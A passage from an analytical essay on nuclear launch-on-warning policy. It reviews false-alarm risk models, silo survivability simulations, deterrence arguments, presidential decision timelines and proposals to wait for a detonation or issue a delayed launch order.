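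That is the chance of a dangerous alarm, which is higher than the chance of war because a leader might still refuse to launch. Wallace and colleagues also did not estimate how often such crises happen. The 49 per cent in the table above comes from the same NORAD data and an arbitrary deadline of 10 minutes, so it is weak support for their result.

A crisis may also lower the standard of evidence. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in their *Appendix and Supplement*, quote Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence would already point towards an attack, so a report from one type of sensor could be enough.

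According to Blair, NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor, so in a nuclear crisis it would treat an unexplained outage as a positive sign of attack. Under these two rules, the crisis would count as one of the two indications and a dead radar as the other, so NORAD could report high confidence in an attack although no sensor had detected a missile. SAC had faced a similar outage in November 1961, but it found an aircraft that could check whether there had been an attack.

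Barrett and colleagues used unresolved missile display conferences to represent these outages in their model, partly because the two were similar in frequency and duration. A single unresolved conference during a crisis could therefore require the president to decide whether to launch. This choice adds many potential alarms, since NORAD held 166 conferences on possible threats for every threat assessment conference. It is also open to question, because officers who have not yet explained a strange infrared signal still have a working sensor, and they may find that less frightening than a sensor that has stopped working.

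### The chance of war in a year

Barrett and colleagues used these pieces to estimate the annual probability that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to occur together, and ran the calculation 10,000 times with inputs chosen at random from plausible ranges.

| Input | Range | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
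| Conferences on possible threats, per country | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD data, 1977 to 1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences, per country | 0 or 2 a year | NORAD data, 1977 to 1983 |
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Time to decide, land-based missiles | US 8 to 25.5 minutes, Russia 2 to 23 | Wallace and colleagues |
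| Time to decide, submarine missiles | US 0 to 5.5 minutes, Russia 0 to 1 | Wallace and colleagues |
| Chance that a leader launches on a serious false alarm in calm times | 0 to 100%, average 33% | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | 0 to 100%, average 50% | No cases |

The model's main version assumes that a mistaken launch could happen at any time. It gives an average probability of 2 per cent a year and a median of 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. In the other version, leaders mistake a false alarm for a real attack only during a crisis. The average is 1 per cent a year and the median 0.3 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.001 to 5 per cent.

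In the main version, about half the risk comes from crises, although with these inputs the two countries would spend less than 0.2 per cent of their time in crisis. The rest comes from calm periods, which many studies of accidental war ignore.

Short decision times greatly increased the estimated risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts that the missiles took as long to arrive as land-based ones, the median estimate in the main version fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. If only one country did so, it fell to 0.5 per cent. Both results assume that the other side could trust the submarines to stay away.

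### What waiting for an explosion would remove

None of these studies directly tested a rule of waiting for an explosion, but Barrett and colleagues tested something close to it, Podvig's suggestion that each country secretly take its forces off alert for part of the time. They counted any false alarm in those periods as harmless. The risk fell by about a quarter if one country did this half the time, and by about half if both did.

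By extension, if one country always waited, the modelled risk of a launch on a false alarm would fall by about half, and the rest would remain until the other country waited too. This assumes, as the model does, that the American and Russian warning systems are equally prone to error. It also assumes that leaders would keep to the rule in a crisis, when the pressure to abandon it would be greatest.

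Even if both countries waited, a terrorist bomb could still lead one of them to retaliate against the other, because the explosion would be real. In the main version of the model, the median rate of serious mistaken warnings is 0.0006 a year from nuclear terrorism, compared with 0.01 from ordinary false alarms. The terrorism figure rests partly on a 2005 survey of security experts, and Barrett and colleagues thought the survey's design had probably made its estimates too high. They also assumed that terrorists would not time an attack to coincide with a crisis, which could make the figure too low.

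The model excludes deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches. RAND considered two further routes to a Russian launch. A conventional war near Russia's borders could escalate, or the automatic Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, could wrongly indicate a nuclear attack. A rule for responding to missile warnings would not prevent a leader from using nuclear weapons first to avoid losing a conventional war.

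The published estimates can't show what share of the total risk of nuclear war comes from false alarms. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2018) put the chance of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50 per cent, counting crises, conventional wars and accidents or misperceptions. That is equivalent to a constant risk of just over 1 per cent a year. The engineer Martin Hellman also estimated about 1 per cent a year from all causes. Barrett and colleagues' median is 0.9 per cent a year for false alarms alone. If all these figures were right, hardly any risk would be left for deliberate attacks, unauthorised launches and escalating wars. More likely, the estimates are too rough to subtract one from another.

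### How far to trust the estimates

The weakest input is the probability that a leader would launch. Barrett and colleagues had only one case from calm times, Yeltsin's decision not to retaliate in 1995, and none from a crisis. They first treated every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Yeltsin's decision then lowered the average for calm times from 50 to 33 per cent. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000 in both calm times and crises, the average risk in the main version would fall from 2 per cent a year to roughly 0.005 per cent. The historical record is not enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

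Oddly, the same method makes each false alarm seem more likely to escalate when false alarms become rarer. Barrett and colleagues estimated how often a threat assessment conference would lead to a missile attack conference from the number of times it had not. If a country has held 32 threat assessment conferences in 37 years without ever going further, the method puts the average chance of going further next time at 1 in 34. With only 16 such conferences, the chance rises to 1 in 18 because there is less evidence of safety. Halving the number of alarms therefore hardly changes the expected number that reach the president. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that the higher chance of escalation partly offsets any fall in the false-alarm rate.

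Decades without a nuclear war provide only a weak check on these estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only an annual risk above 8 per cent. Extending the record to 2026 lowers that limit to about 6 per cent, still three times their average estimate. Past alarms are also ambiguous, since the same incidents can be evidence that the safeguards work or that luck will eventually run out. According to the Hudson Institute, Scott Sagan called this "the catch 22 of close calls".

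Some inputs are also out of date. In 2013, Barrett and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated the chance of a US-Russian crisis, because most of the evidence came from the Cold War. That argument is harder to make since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In the version where leaders believe alarms only during a crisis, doubling the chance of a crisis roughly doubles the risk. All three studies cover only the United States and Russia, so they leave out any false alarms in China's new warning system.

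The Russian half of the model is particularly uncertain because it uses American alarm rates and assumes American-style procedures. Podvig (2025) argues that the dangers of Soviet and Russian incidents can be understood only by considering the country's doctrine, operations and command system. This is a serious objection to applying NORAD's conference counts to Russia, especially if the Soviet Union had no launch-on-warning posture.

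Engineers use similar methods for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thought the approach promising for nuclear deterrence but saw significant difficulties in applying it there. It can reveal routes to war that analysts would otherwise miss, such as a radar failure during a crisis, even when the final probability is little better than a guess. According to Russia Matters' summary of the RAND report, the United States does not appear to have its own consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

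Comparisons between policies are more reliable than the annual probabilities. If a president is equally likely to launch on an unresolved alarm under two policies, the one that leaves half as many alarms unresolved carries half the risk of a mistaken launch, whatever that likelihood is. The comparison fails if one of the policies makes an enemy more likely to attack. Barrett and colleagues treated the chance of a crisis as fixed and left out deliberate attacks, so their results cannot show whether waiting for confirmation would make an attack more likely.

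## Does waiting for impact weaken deterrence?

Waiting for an explosion would make a launch on a false alarm much less likely, but it would be a bad choice if it made a deliberate attack much more likely, as supporters of launch on warning fear. They argue that a first strike could destroy most of the missiles in silos and either kill the leaders or cut them off from their forces. The surviving weapons would then be too few, or too hard to command, to deter anyone. An enemy who knew the country would wait might be tempted to attack.

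Waiting for impact could weaken deterrence because the attacked country might lose its missiles or its leaders before it retaliates. In either case, deterrence weakens only if the enemy believes that retaliation would fail.

### How many silo missiles would survive

A country's ability to destroy another's weapons depends on accuracy, explosive power, the strength of the silos and whether the victim launches before impact or waits (Leitenberg, 2026), so no single number describes that ability.

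In *Launch Under Attack*, a 2023 article in War on the Rocks, Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated Russian attacks on America's 400 silo-based missiles. They ran each simulated attack 10,000 times, using published data on missile accuracy and silo strength. To favour the attacker, they assumed that every Russian weapon worked and that no explosion disturbed the warheads arriving after it.

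If Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, about 205 American missiles would survive. If it fired all its deployed ballistic missiles, including those on submarines, it could aim three or four warheads at each silo, and about 102 American missiles would survive. The larger attack would use 1,386 warheads, 986 more than the smaller one, but would destroy only about 103 more missiles.

American silo missiles now carry one warhead each, so Russia would use about two warheads for every one it destroyed in the smaller attack and nearly five in the larger. By contrast, the new MX missile that Congress was considering in 1981 was to carry ten warheads, so two Soviet warheads might have destroyed all ten.

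Adam Lowther, a deterrence researcher, and Derek Williams, a B-52 officer, replied in the War on the Rocks article *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*. They agreed that the silos would be very hard to destroy, and thought a Russian first strike highly unlikely unless Russia built up a much larger arsenal. But they argued that giving up early launch would make an attack easier. At present, Russia has to try to destroy every silo at once. If the American missiles could not launch quickly, Russia could fire one wave, use satellites to find the surviving silos and aim a second wave only at those.

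Based on Montoya and Kemp's results, aiming two warheads at every silo would take 800 warheads. Aiming one at every silo and then another at each of the 205 silos that survive would do the same damage with 605, about a quarter fewer.

However, Lowther and Williams say that a two-wave attack works only against "de-alerted" missiles, which have been altered so that they take hours or days to launch. Launch after detonation doesn't require that change. The surviving missiles could launch while the second wave was still on its way, unless explosions overhead kept them in their silos. The risk of a two-wave attack is therefore a good argument against de-alerting and against riding out the whole attack, but a weak one against launching after the first confirmed explosion.

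### More warheads for each remaining target?

Montoya and Kemp also claim that the United States would probably have more warheads per target after a Russian strike than before it. They count 138 Russian targets connected with nuclear weapons: 126 silos, seven bases for mobile missiles, three bomber bases and two submarine bases. They assume two aim points for each base, one for each silo, and two warheads for each aim point:

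(126 × 2) + (12 × 2 × 2) = 300 warheads.

That leaves 100 of the 400 silo missiles for leadership, industry and other targets. If Russia fires all its missiles, the United States no longer needs the first 300 warheads, and it has 102 missiles for the other targets, which were meant to require 100.

The gain is smaller than the simulation's margin of error of plus or minus 9 missiles. The calculation also leaves out the three bomber bases, which would still matter after a missile attack. Including them requires another 12 warheads, so the United States would have 102 missiles for a job requiring 112. A fairer claim is that the silo force could do about the same job as before. The claim is much stronger if it includes the submarines, which carry about 1,000 warheads.

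It also depends on Russia firing everything. If Russia fired 400 warheads and kept the rest, many of its silos would still be loaded, and the United States might not know which ones.

Still, the calculation shows that early launch might achieve little against an all-out attack. Nearly three-quarters of the missiles that escaped would be aimed at silos and bases that Russia had just emptied. William Odom criticized the American war plan for the same flaw in 1979.

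### Would the surviving weapons deter?

Submarines are the main reason to think the United States could wait for impact and still retaliate. But the figure of 1,000 covers all the warheads on deployed submarine missiles, and some submarines are always in port. Lowther and Williams point out that Russia could attack the submarines in port with conventional cruise missiles. They also believe that new sensors and underwater drones are making submarines at sea easier to find. American bombers, which have not been on daily alert since 1991, would be exposed too.

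Montoya and Kemp reply that there is no evidence that submarines at sea are becoming vulnerable, and that the United States could return to early launch if they did. This would be a reasonable answer if the change came slowly and American intelligence noticed it, but not if an enemy found a way to track the submarines and kept it secret.

Suppose only half of the submarine warheads were at sea, and the rest were lost along with all the bombers. After the worst attack in the simulation, the United States would have about 500 warheads on submarines and 102 in silos. Launching on warning would raise the total from about 600 to 900.

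Whether 600 surviving warheads are enough depends on which targets they must hit. *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018) estimated that American war plans covered 905 aim points in Russia, China and North Korea. It proposed a shorter list of 445, consisting of leadership sites and the industries and networks that support state power. The 600 warheads would cover that list but not all 905 aim points.

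The shorter list leaves out enemy nuclear forces, so nothing on it has to be destroyed quickly. A president who wanted to destroy the enemy's remaining missiles would have a reason to hurry, because the enemy could launch them at any moment. Blair and colleagues thought five new submarines could support the whole strategy. Three would be at sea, carrying 384 warheads in total. Non-nuclear weapons would cover 30 per cent of the aim points, leaving about 310 for the submarines.

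Russia might attack only the silos and keep enough warheads to destroy American cities if the United States retaliated. Supporters of early launch can therefore also question whether a president who waited for impact would use the surviving weapons. But a president who launched on warning would face the same threat, with less information about what Russia had attacked. Even an attack limited to silos would harm the population. Blair and colleagues expected an exchange aimed at nuclear forces to kill millions of people.

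### Leaders and communications

Opponents of early launch accept that surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch. Blair and colleagues wanted the United States to give up all its silo missiles, but their top priority was repairing its command system, which they called vulnerable and said still used some technology from the 1950s. Acton (2018) described the system as chronically underfunded.

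A country that waits for an explosion also needs reliable explosion sensors. In the 2018 War on the Rocks article on American attack warning, Frank Nuño, a naval officer, and Vaughn Standley, who managed research on these sensors, reported that the air force had ranked detecting explosions 14th of 15 space priorities in 2012. They also described a "silent sensor syndrome". If the ground software requires several sensors to agree before it reports an explosion, it gives fewer false alarms but is more likely to miss a real explosion. An enemy who knew of this weakness might hope to delay retaliation, so a badly designed confirmation rule could weaken deterrence.

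But launching on warning also depends on the president and the communications network. In 1981, the Pentagon found that a submarine attack on the command posts could come too quickly for a president to launch on warning. Launching on warning helps only if the president has time to decide and the first explosions would prevent a later order. The delayed order is meant for this situation.

In the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons' *Questions and Answers About No Launch on Warning*, Alan Phillips considered the related danger that an enemy could explode several weapons hundreds of kilometres up to create a powerful electromagnetic pulse. He thought the missiles could still launch, but admitted that damage to satellites might be a weak point in his argument. He added that the pulse would not affect submarines or their missiles. The submarines would still need to receive an order.

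An attacker would have to succeed against all these targets at once. In *Prove It*, a reply to Nuño and Standley, McDonnell (2018) argued that American forces had so many ground, air and space links to the president and possible successors that no hostile leader could expect to escape retaliation.

### The Phillips and Starr proposal

An attacker planning a first strike would also have to guess whether the other side would really wait. In *Change "Launch on Warning" Policy*, Phillips and Starr (2006) designed a rule, "Retaliatory Launch Only After Detonation", that would keep some of this uncertainty.

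While an attack appeared to be coming, launch crews would complete every launch step except the last. Explosion sensors would send their signals directly to the silos as well as to the command posts, so destroying the command posts would not stop an authorised launch. If a nuclear explosion occurred at the predicted time, the crews would immediately launch every surviving missile. If none occurred, they would return to normal readiness.

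Phillips and Starr thought waiting for impact would delay retaliation by only a few minutes. At the time, each country had about 2,000 warheads ready to launch. They judged that fewer than 100 of these, or less than 5 per cent, could do unacceptable damage. To prevent that, an attacker would need to disable more than 95 per cent within seconds of the first explosion.

Phillips and Starr made two further claims that, if true, would make the rule much easier to adopt than de-alerting. The first was that it would not need reciprocity, because a country that waits prevents its own mistaken launches whatever the other side does. They estimated that if only one of the two countries changed its policy, the risk of war from a false warning would fall by about half. The second was that the rule would not need verification, which they considered undesirable because an enemy certain that the other side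 would wait might be more tempted to strike.

The claim about reciprocity is convincing as long as enough weapons and commanders would survive. The claim about verification involves a trade-off, because Russia has no reason to relax its own policy if it cannot tell that the United States has decided to wait. A secret rule also might not stay secret, since crews would have to practise it and engineers would have to connect the sensors to the silos. An adviser to President Clinton announced something close to such a rule in 1997.

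Lowther and Williams also rely on uncertainty, arguing that early launch deters because the Russian president cannot know whether his warheads would hit empty silos. They say the United States could prove it had given up the option only by de-alerting its missiles. If they are right, an unverified promise to wait would change little for a Russian planner, because the missiles would still be on alert and the US president could still break the promise.

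Both sides agree that the ability to launch quickly may deter an attack even if the president privately intends never to use it before an explosion. They disagree about whether the president should be free to launch before an explosion. That freedom adds deterrence only if the enemy believes in it, and it preserves the risk of a mistaken launch. Phillips conceded that his rule might give up "a tiny element of deterrence", but thought this was worth accepting to remove what he guessed was more than 90 per cent of the current risk.

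Nuño and Standley were more worried about a surprise attack. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, two American radar operators detected the Japanese aircraft, but headquarters said they were friendly. An enemy today could use false information to encourage the same mistake, for example by persuading officers that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere was a meteor. Nuño and Standley supported the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which kept the option of prompt launch partly to deter a surprise attack, and they wanted crews to have unannounced training for such an attack.

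McDonnell objected that the review had assumed the danger of a surprise attack without showing that it was serious or comparing it with the risk of a mistaken launch. He also thought more training for surprise could make crews too ready to launch. His criticism is fair, but the comparison he asked for is difficult because there are records of false alarms but none of attacks that an enemy considered and rejected for fear of a quick response.

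### Early launch as a substitute for protection

In 1981, the Office of Technology Assessment compared early launch directly with other ways to protect land-based missiles. It examined 11 ways of basing the MX and found five that were feasible:

- moving the missiles among a much larger number of shelters, so that the Soviet Union would not know which ones to attack
- adding a missile defence system to those shelters
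- keeping the missiles in silos and launching them before an attack could destroy them
- putting them on small submarines
- dropping them from large aircraft and igniting them in mid-air

The alternatives to early launch were slow or expensive. The planned system of 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters might have had to grow to about 350 missiles and 8,250 shelters by 1990 to keep up with Soviet forces. Small submarines would have been highly survivable but were unlikely to enter service before 1990. Keeping aircraft constantly in the air could have cost $80 billion to $100 billion over ten years.

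Relying on early launch would have avoided these projects, although it would have needed better warning and communications systems. The office judged it technically feasible. But the president would have had to stay in contact with both the sensors and the missiles, and make an "unprecedentedly weighty decision" within minutes, based on data from remote sensors. People would always have worried that an enemy or an error could disrupt the system. The office did not recommend any of the five options, because it thought choosing among their risks was not a purely technical question.

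Documents published by the National Security Archive show that officials had been making similar objections in private for two decades. Around 1960, the State Department's head of policy planning, Gerard Smith, asked why a missile force designed to survive an attack would need to react instantly. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran official with hawkish views on the Soviet Union, said launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. But he thought the United States might be forced to adopt it if its silos became vulnerable.

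That year Harold Brown, the future defense secretary, argued that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the silos risky and unattractive for the Soviet Union, though he did not necessarily want to make it official doctrine. K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, replied that it could encourage either side to act hastily in a crisis. Smith's objection concerns deterrence as well as accidents, because an enemy who fears a mistaken American launch has an extra reason to strike first.

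The 1975 RAND study favoured having the ability to launch early, so that no enemy could assume the missiles would still be in their silos. But its analysts did not think the missiles' survival was important enough to justify depending on early launch. The Pentagon's 1978 study raised a constitutional problem. If the president could not be reached, someone else would need the authority to launch, and that person would have to be alive, fully briefed and ready to decide within minutes.

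Odom doubted the warning system and the value of hitting empty silos. He also feared that the early-launch option could provoke a major Soviet response. The United States would then have started a larger exchange without greatly weakening the Soviet Union's ability to continue it.

Most of these critics did not deny that early launch could deter. Gerard Smith acknowledged in 1970 that Soviet uncertainty about American policy had some deterrent value, but he thought a mistaken Soviet view of that policy would bring more risk than benefit. Brent Scowcroft, President Gerald Ford's national security adviser, by contrast, saw no disadvantage in 1975 in appearing irrational to the Soviet Union on this point.

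### China's build-up and the end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. Lowther and Williams warned in 2023 that Russia might exceed the limits, and that if its arsenal grew much larger, it would no longer matter that Russia had to use two or more warheads to destroy one.

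In Montoya and Kemp's simulations, adding warheads beyond the first 400 destroyed relatively few extra missiles, so a larger Russian force would not necessarily destroy many more silos. But with a larger force, Russia could attack every silo and still keep a large reserve. That would undermine the claim about warheads per target, which depends on Russia having no missiles left. A larger force would not make American submarines at sea easier to find.

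The United States could also add warheads, but this might make its silos more tempting targets. A Minuteman missile can carry three. If all 400 did, a Russian attack with one warhead per silo would destroy about 195 missiles carrying 585 warheads, which is more warheads than Russia would have used.

Montoya and Kemp considered only Russian attacks and Russian targets, but after a Russian strike the United States would still need enough weapons to deter China. The 102 surviving silo missiles would already have targets in Russia, so most of the weapons for deterring China would have to come from submarines.

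The number it would need again depends on the list of targets. Blair and colleagues counted 254 aim points in China in 2018, assuming two for each missile silo. By the same method, the 100 or more new silos that China has probably loaded would add at least 200 aim points to the longer list and none to the shorter one.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Optimal Deterrence* explains that targeting enemy nuclear forces largely determines how many weapons the United States thinks it needs. It accepts that the build-up by America's adversaries makes the country less secure, but argues against responding with more warheads. China's new silos do not greatly weaken the case for waiting if the aim is to threaten unacceptable damage, but early launch and a larger arsenal look more attractive if the aim is to destroy those silos before their missiles launch.

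### When a readier trigger deters more

A simple calculation shows why faster retaliation does not always improve deterrence. Suppose an enemy expects to gain *B* from an attack and to lose *D* if the defender retaliates. Let *r* be the probability of retaliation if the enemy attacks, and *f* the probability that the defender retaliates by mistake if it does not. The enemy's expected result is *B* − *rD* if it attacks and −*fD* if it holds back. Attacking is therefore the better choice if

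*B* > (*r* − *f*) × *D*.

Deterrence depends on the difference between *r* and *f*. Launching on warning can raise both, because the defender can use missiles that an attack would have destroyed but could also launch in response to a false alarm. The invented figures below are for a single severe crisis.

| Defender's force | Rule | Retaliation after an attack (*r*) | Retaliation without an attack (*f*) | Difference |
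| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly survivable | Wait for an explosion | 95% | 0% | 95 points |
| Mostly survivable | Launch on warning | 97% | 3% | 94 points |
| Mostly vulnerable | Wait for an explosion | 40% | 0% | 40 points |
| Mostly vulnerable | Launch on warning | 80% | 3% | 77 points |

In this example, launching on warning slightly weakens deterrence if the defender's force is survivable, because the enemy has more reason to fear being struck even if it does nothing, but strengthens deterrence considerably if the force is vulnerable. In both cases, the defender accepts a 3 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

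Montoya and Kemp make the extreme version of this argument. They say the United States would respond to a real attack anyway, so launching on warning makes retaliation more likely only when there is no attack. This is true only if *r* would be the same under both rules, which requires leaders and communications to survive, not just missiles.

The calculation assumes there is only one possible attacker. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) developed a model with several. They designed it mainly for cyberattacks, whose source is often hard to identify. The defender sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack has occurred and who was responsible. The defender gains by retaliating against the right attacker and loses by retaliating against the wrong one.

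The defender can make three mistakes: raising a false alarm, failing to detect a real attack, and blaming the wrong attacker. If one country becomes more aggressive, the defender is more likely to suspect it after any attack and less likely to suspect other countries. Those countries then have less fear of punishment, so they become more aggressive too.

Baliga and colleagues found that some improvements in the defender's information always strengthen deterrence. These include reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks without making the attackers harder to identify. Deterrence also improves if the defender misses attacks it would otherwise have blamed on an innocent country, because blaming the wrong country weakens deterrence more than missing the attack does.

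Other improvements can weaken deterrence, including detecting more attacks whose source is unclear and pursuing too much certainty about who was responsible. For example, a defender that used to retaliate on good but imperfect evidence might start to hold back whenever the evidence falls short of a new, higher standard.

A defender can deter more by committing to a policy in advance. Under that policy, it should respond more strongly when the evidence clearly identifies the attacker, but may need to respond less when the source is particularly ambiguous. It should not retaliate more readily after every signal. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, a 2019 article by the same three researchers, recommends combining aggressive retaliation in clear cases with restraint in unclear ones.

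For nuclear weapons, this suggests that the rule should depend on how easily an attack can be traced. Hundreds of missiles launched from a country's silo fields leave little doubt about where they came from, so a firm promise to retaliate once the attack is confirmed should deter. A single missile from the ocean or a smuggled bomb is harder to trace, like a cyberattack. A promise to retaliate quickly would then mainly endanger whichever country looked most suspicious, and another attacker could strike expecting that country to be blamed.

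The model leaves out two of the main concerns about nuclear forces. An attack in the model does not destroy the defender's means of retaliation, so the model does not settle the argument about silos. It also does not include an innocent country striking first because it fears being blamed. But the finding on false alarms applies to both sides of the debate. Confirmation that removes false alarms without missing real attacks makes threats safer and more credible, because a defender that trusts its warnings has less reason to hesitate.

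### States with fewer submarines or less time

Phillips and Starr limited their proposal to the United States and Russia on the grounds that a war between the two could destroy civilisation, but the size of the arsenals also matters to their argument. If 5 per cent of its warheads survive, a country with 2,000 still has 100, while a country with 50 has only two or three, which an enemy might hope to stop with missile defences.

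Even Russia is less secure than the United States. Blair and colleagues estimated that about 270 American warheads would be enough to threaten Russia with a sudden strike on its leadership and command system. Two of their proposed submarines, with 128 warheads each, could carry almost that many. The submarines that allow the United States to wait therefore make it harder for Russia to wait. This is why Blair and colleagues wanted American submarines to need 24 to 72 hours of preparation before they could fire.

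China has a stronger reason than the United States to consider early launch if it fears that most of its missiles would not survive an attack. In the threshold formula, its loss from waiting is larger, so a lower probability of attack could justify launching. But China could reduce that loss by putting more missiles on submarines or mobile launchers, which would improve deterrence without making a false alarm more dangerous.

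Having a small submarine force is not always a reason to launch early. Britain, for example, has no silo missiles that it could lose by waiting. If an enemy secretly found and sank its only submarine on patrol, a warning of incoming missiles would come too late to help. The case for early launch depends on how much of the force is in places that an enemy can target, and whether it could escape in time.

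A short flight time makes waiting more dangerous, because a state might lose many of its weapons, but it also makes launching on warning less practical. Missiles between India and Pakistan could arrive within several minutes, which leaves hardly any time to check a report, reach a leader and launch reliably. A state in that position would gain more from hiding or dispersing its missiles before a crisis than from shortening the decision by another minute.

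## Decision time and the delayed order

An American president warned of Russian land-based missiles would have longer to decide than a leader in India or Pakistan, but published estimates range from two minutes to twelve. The shortest comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. After subtracting the time needed to assess the warning and launch the missiles, it gives the president "at best 2-3 minutes". President Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had six minutes. Blair's timeline allows seven minutes between the first briefing and the decision. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of American launch authority, reports expert estimates of less than ten minutes, and Brown and Lewis quote a maximum of twelve in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*.

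The president's decision time depends partly on what counts as its start. If staff reached the president at minute 4, the earliest point on Blair's timeline, 13 minutes would remain until the decision, but nearly half of that time would pass before the president had heard the options.

### How long a launch takes

Estimates of launch preparation times also differ, partly because they cover different steps. Brown and Lewis allow two minutes for silo missiles. Knight-Boyle gives the same figure, counted from when the crews receive the order. Blair allows five minutes from the president's decision to the first launch, and up to five more for the remaining missiles. According to the National Security Archive, a 1975 RAND report estimated that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the decision.

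Brown and Lewis give 12 minutes for submarines, and Knight-Boyle gives about 15. On Blair's timeline, 18 to 23 minutes pass between the president's decision and the first submarine launch. Each submarine then fires one missile every 15 seconds.

Even if the president decides at minute 17, the submarines cannot start firing before minute 35, at least five minutes after the first Russian warheads explode. An early decision therefore allows only the silo missiles to launch before impact. The other reason to decide early is that the president might not live to give a later order.

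### One attack under four rules

The table shows the timeline of a real attack by land-based missiles, using Blair's times where he gives them. It assumes that the first warhead explodes at minute 27, that a president who waits for that explosion orders a launch one minute later, and that the attack ends before minute 60. Under the delayed order, the president decides at minute 17 to strike three hours later.

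| Minute | What the president knows | Launch on warning | Launch after detonation | Ride-out | Delayed order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Satellites have detected launches; radars may not have reported | No order | No order | No order | No order |
| 17 | Radars have confirmed missiles in flight | President orders a launch and can still cancel it | President waits; crews can prepare | President waits | President orders a strike for minute 197 |
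| 22 | Likely targets | First silo missiles leave and nobody can recall them; president can still stop the submarines | Nothing to cancel | Nothing to cancel | President can still cancel the whole strike |
| 27 | The first explosion proves the attack | Last silo missiles leave | First losses, perhaps including the president; a survivor orders a launch at minute 28 | Same losses; no order | Same losses, but the order stands if the president dies |
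| 33 | More explosions | Submarines are about to fire | First surviving silo missiles leave | More silos lost | More silos lost; a surviving president can cancel or change the strike |
| 60 | The attack is over; damage is partly clear | American warheads have landed | Submarines have begun firing | President or successor can respond, with no deadline | President or successor can still cancel or change the strike |
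| 197 | More about the damage and the attacker | | | Still no deadline | Surviving forces strike unless someone has cancelled |

In this example, launching after detonation saves few of the silo missiles that the attack would destroy, because the first surviving missiles don't launch until six minutes after the first explosion. Crews could remove most of that delay by completing every step but the last in advance, as Phillips and Starr proposed.

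If the alarm is false, the predicted explosions will have failed to happen by about minute 30. Under launch on warning, the first silo missiles will have left eight minutes earlier. The president could still stop the submarines from launching, but the silo missiles would hit Russia, which would probably retaliate. Under launch after detonation and under ride-out, no launch order will have been given. Under the delayed order, the president has more than two and a half hours to cancel the strike.

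### Judging a nuclear posture by the time it gives

Andrew Brown and Jeffrey Lewis, researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argue that policy should aim to give the president as much time as possible to decide. They were responding to proposals for de-alerting, such as pinning open the missiles' safety switches, piling soil on the silos or storing the warheads elsewhere. In a crisis, each side might rush to reverse these steps before the other could, which would put more pressure on the president.

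By this standard, a submarine that is ready to fire can be better than a silo missile that needs a day's preparation, because the president can expect the submarine to survive. Brown and Lewis would therefore keep some forces on alert and change the president's instructions to the military. Planners would have to prepare options in which the forces held back for "days or longer", and crews would practise for that delay. The president would use that time to confirm that an attack had happened, how large it was and who was responsible.

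In 2009, a bipartisan commission led by two former defense secretaries, William Perry and James Schlesinger, also rejected de-alerting. It recommended giving both the American and Russian presidents more time and information. Issuing new instructions costs less than building new missiles, but it would not help if the president died in the first hour or lost contact with the submarines.

### Winnefeld's "decide under attack"

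The delayed order is meant to let a president wait without risking that no one will be left to order retaliation. Winnefeld (2019) called it "decide under attack" in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*. He was a retired admiral who had commanded NORAD and served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

After a warning, the president would order a strike to begin a few hours later. Bombers would take off at once, while the submarines and any surviving silo missiles waited. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If it was real and the president died, the crews would carry out the order. A president who survived could change the targets as more information arrived.

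After watching many exercises, Winnefeld thought presidents were very likely to be unsure in the few minutes available, and might then launch by mistake or fail to respond to a real attack. Presidents could still launch immediately if they were certain.

In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to cyberattacks and to errors in warning systems that use machine learning. Terrorists might fake an attack to start a war between nuclear powers, and a delay would leave time for the deception to be exposed by other sensors or by the absence of explosions. An enemy might also use a cyberattack to confuse the president during a real strike, but would gain less from doing so if it expected a delayed retaliation order to be in force already.

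Winnefeld proposed "decide under attack" as an additional option, while Falcone and colleagues wanted it to replace launch under attack as the American posture. They argued that having the faster option pushes a president to trust an uncertain warning. But the new posture, like any promise to wait, would not stop a frightened president from launching at once.

The two proposals also treat bombers differently. Falcone and colleagues suggested that the president might keep them on the ground if the warning was doubtful, to limit escalation. The United States could then lose them if the attack was real.

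Neither version gives the president more time for the first decision, because the order must still go out before a warhead can kill the president or cut communications. But the president gains hours in which to cancel the order, so the proposal depends on whether a cancellation would work.

### If the cancellation never arrives

Winnefeld acknowledged the danger that, after a false warning and a delayed order, the whole command system might fail, or the president might become incapacitated with no successor at hand. He thought the chance of all this happening together was minuscule.

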